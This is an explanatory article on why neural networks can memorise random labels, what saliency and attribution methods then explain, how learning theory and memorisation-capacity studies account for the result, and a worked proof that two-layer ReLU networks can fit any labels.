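# Explaining neural networks that have memorised random labels, and telling meaningful explanations from noise

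## What does it mean to explain a classifier, and what changes when its labels are random?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list of names. Many classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A person can learn very little from those numbers about why a picture received its label, so researchers have developed separate methods to explain individual outputs, usually by marking the parts of the picture that mattered most. Anyone can apply these methods to any trained network, including one whose training labels were assigned at random.

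Suppose an engineer gives every picture in a collection a random label, so that a photograph of a bird happens to be labelled "truck", and then trains a network until it returns the assigned label for every picture. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that real networks can do this. The engineer then applies a standard explanation method to find out which pixels led to "truck". The result is a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels mattered more, and the bright pixels follow the bird's outline. But a bird's outline is not evidence of a truck, and the random labels have no connection to the outlines, so it is unclear what the map explains.

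### Training, testing and memorising

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, which a program represents as a list of 3,072 numbers, called input features, giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define a classifier as a function $h$ that assigns a label to every possible input. A trained classifier therefore also labels pictures outside the collection, correctly or not.

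A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total $z$ through a simple function. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), this function is $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure takes a few training examples at a time, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on them, makes those changes, and repeats.

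Two error rates describe the result. For $m$ training examples, each a picture $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, they are

$$L_{\text{train}}(h) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{m}, \qquad L_{\text{true}}(h) = P\big(h(X) \neq Y\big),$$

where $(X, Y)$ is a fresh example from the same source. Training accuracy is one minus the first rate. Nobody can calculate the second directly, so researchers estimate it from test examples that they kept out of training, and the share of correct predictions there is the test accuracy. A network generalises if it predicts correctly on examples that played no part in its training.

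When labels are random, the true error $L_{\text{true}}$ is known in advance. If each label is drawn independently from ten equally likely classes, any classifier matches the label of a new picture with probability one tenth, so $L_{\text{true}}$ is always 0.9. Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that there is "nothing to learn" from such data. A network that still reaches zero training error has memorised its labels, meaning that it reproduces them in a way that doesn't help on unseen examples. The term describes this outcome without specifying how the weights produce it. Training accuracy alone is not enough to detect memorisation, because a network with a perfect training score can have a true error of 0.9 or one close to zero.

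A second common way to produce random labels is to shuffle the true labels among the training pictures, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) does. Shuffling keeps the number of pictures in each class the same, and it breaks the connection between picture and label as drawing new labels at random does.

### Explanations computed after training

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are too complicated to read directly. It need not be secret, since the engineer in the example has every weight of the network, but printing them all out would do little to explain how it works.

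A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a local explanation algorithm as one that takes a function $f$ and a point $x_0$ and returns an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ of the output at that point. Some algorithms also need the input distribution. None of the methods below takes the training labels as an input, so the labels can affect an explanation only through the trained weights.

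Researchers disagree about how closely such an account matches the model's own workings. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc methods approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to the original model. That objection applies to methods that fit a simpler model to the original's outputs, but it seems too strong for methods that differentiate the network itself. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes the more modest argument that even an approximate explanation can help a user understand how a system behaves.

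Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions. An attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to one prediction. A saliency map displays the scores for an image as a picture.

### How the scores are calculated

Write $f(x)$ for the network's score for the class under explanation, "truck" in the example, and $\phi_i$ for the attribution to feature $x_i$. The simplest choice is the gradient,

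$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays put. It is meant to show which pixels the score is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map by taking the absolute value of each derivative and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's coefficient is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one picture a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives are that function's coefficients. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object that the class names. In the bird photograph there is no such object.

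Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying each input feature by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature is meant to show how much the feature contributes to the score, whereas the gradient alone shows how sensitive the score is to it. In a linear model without a constant term, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the contributions $w_i x_i$ add up exactly to the output, but in a neural network the corresponding products generally do not.

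Both scores can be zero for a feature that affects the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU unit, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as $x$ increases to 2. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, although only $x$ could have changed the output.

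Their remedy, integrated gradients, begins by choosing a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For images Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients met on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

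The purpose is to divide the change in output between baseline and input among the features. The division is exact, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient for that feature at that point. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, the total change in output. In the one-unit example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the rise in output. Completeness is also useful for checking algebra. For a linear model, the formula gives $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. Adebayo and colleagues print half that amount, which must be a slip, because the scores would then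 add up to only half of the change.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but each feature's share still depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong, because each is relative to a different baseline.

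Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. Software computes gradients by backpropagation: it starts at the output and passes a signal $r$ back through the network, layer by layer. Where the signal reaches a ReLU unit whose total on the forward pass was $z$, ordinary backpropagation lets it through if $z$ is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), added a second condition:

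$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } r > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A negative signal means that a unit pushes the output down, so the extra condition keeps only the paths that push it up. This is meant to give a sharp picture of the patterns in the image that activate the chosen output, but the result is no longer the gradient of $f$, or in general of any function the network computes. Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of the gradient.

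Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and record each filter's response at every position in a grid called a feature map. Later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that its patterns are the most closely related to whole classes while its grids still keep track of position. With $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ for the number of positions in it, the method computes

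$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k,\; 0\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the class score. The heat map $M$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative entries set to zero, and is meant to show which regions of the image support the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, $M$ is only 14 by 14, so Grad-CAM can locate a bird but can barely pick out its beak.

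SHAP comes from game theory, where Shapley in 1953 proposed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Let $v(J)$ be the expected output of the model when only the features in the set $J$ are known. With $d$ features in all,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{J \not\ni i} \frac{|J|! \, (d - |J| - 1)!}{d!} \Big( v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J) \Big),$$

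where the sum runs over every set $J$ that leaves out feature $i$. The fractions look forbidding but have a simple reading. Reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ appears, and average over all orders. SHAP is meant to show how each feature moves the output away from the model's average, and its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus that average. The cost is considerable. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features, against the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. In practice, software samples some of the sets, or treats whole patches of an image as single features.

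### A description of the network or of the world

An explanation of a prediction can serve two different purposes, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a bank and a laboratory. An applicant whom the bank has refused a loan wants to know what to change to get one. The explanation must therefore describe the bank's own model accurately, even if the model is poor, and give no credit to features the model never uses. A cancer biologist who trains a model to predict how patients' cells respond to a drug wants to know which genes matter. The biologist has little interest in the model itself, and another model that fitted the data equally well would do.

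SHAP makes the choice explicit, because the result depends on how one fills in the unknown features when calculating $v(J)$. Suppose a model returns its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and a second feature always equals the first in the data. If the calculation draws unknown features independently of the known ones, $x_1$ gets all the credit, which correctly describes the model. If it infers unknown features from the known ones, learning $x_2$ is as good as learning $x_1$, so the two share the credit equally. This is wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it correctly reflects that the two features are interchangeable in the data.

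An explanation is true of the network if it correctly describes how the network's output depends on its input or its parts. It is true of the data if it correctly describes a relation between inputs and labels in the world. People often confuse the two. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that current interpretation methods conflate auditing a model with drawing conclusions about the phenomenon it models. When the labels are true, this confusion may do little harm. A network that reliably recognises birds it has not seen before must be using something correlated with being a bird, so a good description of the network is at least a rough guide to birds.

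Random labels remove that guarantee. The photograph of the bird was labelled "truck" at random, so its outline has no relation to the label that a saliency map could correctly identify, apart from coincidences in the particular draw. The network still computes a "truck" score from the bird's pixels through a definite series of multiplications and additions, and a saliency map can describe that calculation well or badly.

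## Do real networks fit labels that mean nothing?

Before 2016, researchers usually explained a network's good performance on new pictures by saying that either its design or a restraint the engineer added during training kept it from simply memorising its training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang and four colleagues, tested both explanations with a method from statistics.

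Zhang and colleagues used a version of the randomisation test from statistics. To check whether a drug works, a statistician shuffles the records of who received the drug and who received a placebo, recalculates the difference between the two groups, and repeats this many times. If shuffled records often give a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is weak evidence that the drug works. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on true labels, trained another network of the same design on a copy of the data with random labels, and compared the two.

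### Six versions of the same data

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, in six conditions:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability $p$, a class drawn at random replaces the label of a picture.
- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every picture in the training and test sets.
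- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each picture.
- Gaussian noise: pixels drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and variance as the real pictures.

Each picture kept the same random label throughout training, so there was something fixed to memorise. The researchers also used the same hyperparameters as for true labels. Hyperparameters are the settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the size of each training step.

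The five networks were a small version of Inception (a convolutional design), the same network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the responses inside each layer), a small version of AlexNet (an older convolutional network), and two multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without convolution). The results below come from training without any added restraint.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
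|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Three of the five networks reproduced all 50,000 random labels, and the other two missed about 90 and 330. On test pictures, all five had an accuracy within a percentage point of the 10% expected from guessing. Each network is over-parameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than training examples. These networks have between 24 and 35 weights per training picture, and the paper proves that such a surplus is enough in principle to fit any labels.

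The networks also fitted the data when the pictures were replaced with random pixels or Gaussian noise, and they began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues guess that this is because two pictures of noise are already very different, whereas two photographs of birds are similar, and the network has to learn to separate them if one is labelled "truck" and the other "frog".

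The networks reached perfect training accuracy at every level of label corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. They learned whatever real pattern was left and also memorised the exceptions.

CIFAR-10 is small, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the full-sized Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels, or about 1.2 million of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The same design trained on true labels, also without explicit regularisation, classified 59.80% of test pictures correctly. The researchers had not tuned the training for random labels, and they thought some tuning would probably have raised training accuracy to 100%.

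### Regularisation does not reliably prevent it

One objection is that engineers rarely train networks without regularisation, a general term for techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Data augmentation replaces each picture with altered copies, such as cropped or mirrored ones.

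Inception V3 still fitted 87.81% of the random labels on ImageNet with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. The score was higher with more regularisation, so differences of a few points here probably mean little. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the small Inception and the three-layer perceptron still reached 100%, and the one-layer perceptron reached 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge, so weight decay at its default strength did stop one of the four networks from memorising the labels.

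The small Inception still fitted random labels when the training images were augmented, but it took longer. It reached 99.93% accuracy on the training set with random cropping, and 99.28% with mirroring and rotations of up to 25 degrees. Both runs needed more passes through the data and a decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.95. (The paper calls this the weight decay factor, probably by mistake, since 0.95 is the rate at which its training steps shrink.) The network therefore also returned "truck" for the bird when the image was mirrored or tilted, so it had memorised more than one exact grid of pixel values.

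Regularisation also mattered less for networks trained on true labels than many had assumed, and far less than the choice of architecture. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%, while the three-layer perceptron, trained with weight decay, reached only 53.35%.

### Noise takes longer, and patterns usually come first

Networks take longer to train on random labels than on real ones. The error takes longer to start falling, though it then falls quickly, and Zhang and colleagues put the total slowdown at a small constant factor. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, thought that this understated the difference. They accepted that networks can memorise noise, and asked whether networks learn real data in the same way.

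In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data, 100 times, with different starting weights and orderings. If a network memorises each example separately, no example should be consistently easier than another. With real data, the perceptron got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random pixels, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Real pictures with random labels fell in between, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was still making some use of patterns the pictures share.

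The clearest evidence comes from data with partly random labels. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as training went on. So the network learned the real patterns first, and fitting the random labels later made its predictions on new pictures worse.

Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on noise had many more held-out pictures close to a decision boundary, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice would change the predicted class. They also found that dropout, at a suitable strength, could hold back the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. They searched a wide range of dropout rates, while the ImageNet run that reached 91.18% used a standard setting, which can explain the different results. They describe dropout's effect as control over the speed of memorisation,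 which seems the safer reading.

### What the result did to learning theory

Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee in advance that a classifier's true error will be close to its training error. Many of its guarantees rest on a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and one of the standard measures, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment above. Take two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and $n$ training inputs. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers it is

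$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{s_1, \dots, s_n}{\text{average}} \;\; \max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n},$$

where each $s_i$ is the result of a fair coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$. The product $s_i h(x_i)$ is $1$ if the classifier matches the flip and $-1$ if it doesn't. The maximum picks out the classifier in the class that matches best, and the average runs over all possible flips. A class with a single member scores 0, because one fixed classifier matches half the flips on average. A class that can match any sequence of flips scores 1.

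The guarantee built on this measure holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for every $h$ in the class:

$$L_{\text{true}}(h) \leq L_{\text{train}}(h) + R(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If networks can fit random labels perfectly, the middle term is about 1. The right-hand side is then at least 1, and no error rate can exceed 1, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the error. The experiments used ten or a thousand classes instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for two.

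Two other standard tools fail in related ways. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way, so a class that fits arbitrary labels on the whole training set has a VC dimension too large to be useful. Uniform stability measures the most that swapping one training example for another can change the result of training. It ignores how the labels relate to the pictures, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

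The same architecture and training procedure produced one network with a test error of about 14% and another with about 90%. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture and procedure is identical for both networks, so it can't explain the difference. Because training ran smoothly on random labels, Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes networks easy to train must be different from whatever makes them generalise.

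*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021) restated the case and turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. The test is to calculate the measure for natural data and for randomised data, and to discard it if the results are the same.

Theorists had meanwhile tried measures that depend on the trained weights, which do differ between the two networks. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found a serious problem with this approach. Several of the new bounds based on these measures grew with the size of the training set, while the test error fell.

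### Is this peculiar to neural networks?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that fitting random labels is not unique to neural networks, and that theory never needed rethinking. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalty favours low-order terms, so the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can still bend enough to pass through pure noise. Another is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between inputs. As more of the CIFAR-10 labels are altered, it still makes no training errors, and its test accuracy declines gradually, as it does for the networks.

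The 2016 paper contains evidence for this view. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method, which also predicts from similarities, to fit the true CIFAR-10 training labels exactly. Fitting it means solving one large system of linear equations, which has a solution for any labels. With the true labels, the test error was 46% on raw pixels and 17% after a layer of random convolutional filters.

Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail. The disagreement is about whether anything else in the older theory succeeds, and the candidate is a bound that depends on how far one can compress the trained network. Suppose a file of $C$ bits is enough to store it. Leaving out some small terms,

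$$L_{\text{true}}(h) \leq L_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2n}}.$$

Random labels drawn from ten classes carry $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits each. Anyone who has the pictures and a network that fits them perfectly can read off all the labels, so on average the file needs at least $n \log_2 10$ bits. The square root in the bound is then at least $\sqrt{(\ln 10)/2} \approx 1.07$, whatever the size of the training set. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about test error. This is the correct result, because memorising random labels doesn't help a network predict new ones. For true labels the file can be much smaller, and Wilson cites a bound of this kind that puts the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

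Wilson seems to be right on this narrow point. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no one had yet found a precise formal measure under which such large networks are simple, and compressed size is such a measure. It also passes their 2021 test. But it doesn't explain why training produces a compressible network when the data allow one, and Wilson describes the stronger tendency of larger models to do so as an open question.

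If Wilson is right, the difficulty with explanations also applies to models other than neural networks. Any model flexible enough to fit noise can learn to predict a meaningless label, and someone may then try to explain that prediction.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept that networks generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain, and propose to stop looking for worst-case guarantees. They want a theory to predict the average course of training, much as mechanics predicts the motion of bodies, and experiments to test its predictions. They are optimistic because researchers can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, but they call present understanding "primitive".

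### How much noise can a model hold?

The 2016 experiments showed that networks can memorise, but not how much. Recent work has measured the limit, mostly in language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model has stored a sentence or has learned the language well enough to predict it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore trained models on random tokens, where there is no language to learn. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight.

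Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method, and their set-up shows how it works. Each sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits and a sequence $x$ carries 704. A model that gives the sequence probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so the number of bits it has memorised is

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big).$$

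For each sequence, a model that guesses uniformly scores 0 bits, and one that is certain of every correct token scores 704. The total over the training set grows as the researchers add sequences, until the model reaches its capacity. One configuration stored 620,000 bits when the training set contained 1.4 million, the same amount when it contained 2.9 million, and 653,000 when it contained 5.8 million. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored random sequences that the models had never seen, and found less than a quarter of a bit in each.

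A small model stored 3.95 bits per weight when all its weights were trained. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen, stored between 2.0 and 3.4. Provided that training could also adjust the overall scale of the output, an adapter attached to a network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per weight, against 2.96 for one attached to a network trained on Wikipedia text. So a model doesn't need useful features to memorise noise.

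These figures vary with the amount of training and between experiments. The figure of 3.95 was only 3.04 after a sixteenth of the training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements on stored facts that gave 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only about 0.785 bits per weight from small, two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their models memorised one random label per input instead of a whole sequence, which may account for part of the difference.

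Even the lowest of these figures makes the 2016 result look less surprising. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 random labels of about 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. The small Inception had 1.65 million weights, so it had to store only about a tenth of a bit per weight. Convolutional networks may differ from transformers in how much they can store, but the margin leaves room for a large difference.

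Song and Ye also found a regularity in how long memorising takes. If $f$ is the share of a model's capacity that the random labels take up, the number of passes through the data before it fits 99% of them is roughly

$$T \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f},$$

for values of $f$ between about 0.02 and 0.5. Labels that fill a tenth of the capacity take some 37 passes, and labels that fill half of it take about 3,100. The formula is a fit to measurements and has no derivation behind it, but it accounts for an observation that others had made earlier, that larger models memorise the same data faster.

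Results from Song and Ye complicate the finding that networks learn patterns first. They trained the same family of models on division modulo a prime number, a task with an exact rule. Small models learned the rule straight away, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the answers. Larger ones often memorised the training examples first and began to generalise only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. At least in this task, whether a model memorises or generalises first seems to depend on which is faster for a model of its size.

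*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large transformers can memorise a random binary sequence after seeing it once. A model that has already memorised many random sequences also needs fewer presentations to memorise a new one, even though it can't predict the new sequence any better than before.

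## Why can a network with more weights than examples fit any labels?

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* also proves that about two weights per training example can be enough to fit any labels. The networks in its experiments had far more. The proof is short and shows how to calculate suitable weights from the inputs and labels, without any training.

Theorem 1 of that paper is about two-layer ReLU networks with $2n + d$ weights. It states that for any $n$ different inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, and any $n$ target outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, some setting of the weights makes the network return exactly $y_i$ at the $i$-th input. The inputs have to differ because a network always gives the same output for the same input. The theorem puts no other condition on the inputs or the targets.

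### The proof

The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\; 0),$$

where $a \cdot x$ stands for $a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d$. There are $d$ numbers in $a$, $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, which makes $2n + d$. All $n$ hidden units use the same $a$, so the network reduces each input to a single number before doing anything else.

We first choose $a$ so that the projections $t_i = a \cdot x_i$ are all different. This is always possible because two different inputs have the same projection only if $a$ is perpendicular to their difference. Each pair of inputs therefore rules out one flat slice of the possible directions, and finitely many slices can't fill the space. In practice, almost any direction drawn at random will work. We then number the inputs so that $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$.

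Next, place one threshold just before each projection:

$$b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < \dots < b_n < t_n.$$

Hidden unit $j$ then outputs zero on every example before the $j$-th and a positive number from the $j$-th onwards.

With $a$ and $b$ fixed, the conditions $c(x_i) = y_i$ are $n$ linear equations in the $n$ unknowns $w_1, \dots, w_n$. As a matrix equation they read

$$\begin{pmatrix} t_1 - b_1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ t_2 - b_1 & t_2 - b_2 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ t_n - b_1 & t_n - b_2 & \cdots & t_n - b_n \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ \vdots \\ w_n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ \vdots \\ y_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

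The matrix is lower triangular, meaning that everything above the diagonal is zero, and every entry on the diagonal is positive. The first equation contains only $w_1$, so it gives $w_1 = y_1 / (t_1 - b_1)$. The second contains only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $w_1$ is now known. Continuing downwards,

$$w_i = \frac{y_i - \sum_{j<i} w_j (t_i - b_j)}{t_i - b_i}.$$

The denominator is never zero, so there is always exactly one solution, which completes the proof. The labels appear only in the last step, as numbers on the right-hand side. The proof never uses any relation between a label and its input, so it holds for both true and random labels.

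### Two networks for the same four labels

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, we label each of four points in the plane by flipping a coin, then project the points in two different directions.

| Point | Label | Projection with $a = (1, 2)$ | Projection with $a = (3, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | +1 | 4 | 2 |

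In both cases the projections are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so the thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 fit between them. For $a = (1, 2)$ the labels in order of projection are +1, −1, −1, +1, and the equations are

$$\begin{aligned} 0.5\,w_1 &= 1 \\ 1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= -1 \\ 2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= -1 \\ 3.5\,w_1 + 2.5\,w_2 + 1.5\,w_3 + 0.5\,w_4 &= 1. \end{aligned}$$

Solving from the top gives $w = (2, -8, 12, -8)$. Call this network A.

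For $a = (3, 1)$ the order of the points changes to (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 1), and the labels in that order are −1, +1, +1, −1. The left-hand sides stay the same and every right-hand side changes sign, so $w = (-2, 8, -12, 8)$. We call this network B.

Each network has ten weights (two in $a$, four thresholds and four output weights), and each returns all four labels exactly. Now try the new point (2, 0). In network A its projection is 2, the same as that of (0, 1), so the output has to be the same too:

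$$2 \times 1.5 - 8 \times 0.5 = -1.$$

In network B its projection is 6, beyond all four training points, and the output is

$$-2 \times 5.5 + 8 \times 4.5 - 12 \times 3.5 + 8 \times 2.5 = 3.$$

If the sign of the output decides the class, the two networks put (2, 0) in opposite classes. Network B's output rises linearly without limit past the last threshold, so its output at (2, 0) isn't one of the two label values.

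Neither answer is wrong, because a coin flip could have given (2, 0) either label. If we add (2, 0) to the list as a fifth example with any target, the theorem guarantees that some network with twelve weights fits all five. A perfect fit to four labels therefore doesn't limit the output at a fifth point, unless something else restricts the choice of network.

Trained networks behave similarly. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), image classifiers that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs. In the same experiments, networks needed to see each example fewer times before memorising it as the training set grew, even when the inputs were random pixels. This differs from the theorem's recipe, which uses one hidden unit for each example. If trained networks also stored each example separately, the number of times they needed to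 see one shouldn't depend on how many others there were.

### What the theorem leaves out

The count of $2n + d$ is lower than an ordinary perceptron of the same width would have, because it counts the shared direction $a$ only once. The CIFAR-10 experiments used pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, so $d = 2{,}352$ and $n = 50{,}000$, and the theorem's network has 102,352 weights. An ordinary perceptron has separate incoming weights for each hidden unit, so with 50,000 hidden units it would have about 117.7 million weights. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the one-hidden-layer perceptron that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had 512 hidden units and 1.2 million weights.

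*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) extends an idea that Baum published in 1988 to fit any labels for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. The construction splits the examples into groups of $d$. For each group, it finds the flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through those $d$ points and no other examples. Four ReLU units can produce a function that equals $v \cdot x$ in a thin layer around that surface and zero at all the other examples. Choosing $v$ so that $v \cdot x_i = y_i$ at the $d$ points means solving $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns. Adding the functions for all the groups fits every label with $4 \lceil n/d \rceil$ hidden units, where the brackets mean rounding up. This works if no flat surface contains more than $d$ of the examples, which is true of typical inputs. The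 cropped CIFAR-10 pictures would need 88 units, far fewer than 512.

The weights can also be large. In network A the targets are all 1 or −1, but one weight is 12. Zhang and colleagues note that the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular matrix is the smallest of the gaps $t_i - b_i$, and suggest that this gives reasonable bounds on $w$. The smallest eigenvalue alone doesn't seem to be enough. If the matrix were symmetric, a smallest eigenvalue of 0.5 would limit the length of $w$ in the example to 4, but it isn't symmetric, and the actual length is about 16.6. With the same spacing and labels that alternate between +1 and −1, the weights grow in size as 2, 8, 16, 24 and so on, and the 50,000th is about 400,000. Moving each threshold down to just above the previous projection fixes this, and no weight is then much larger than 4.

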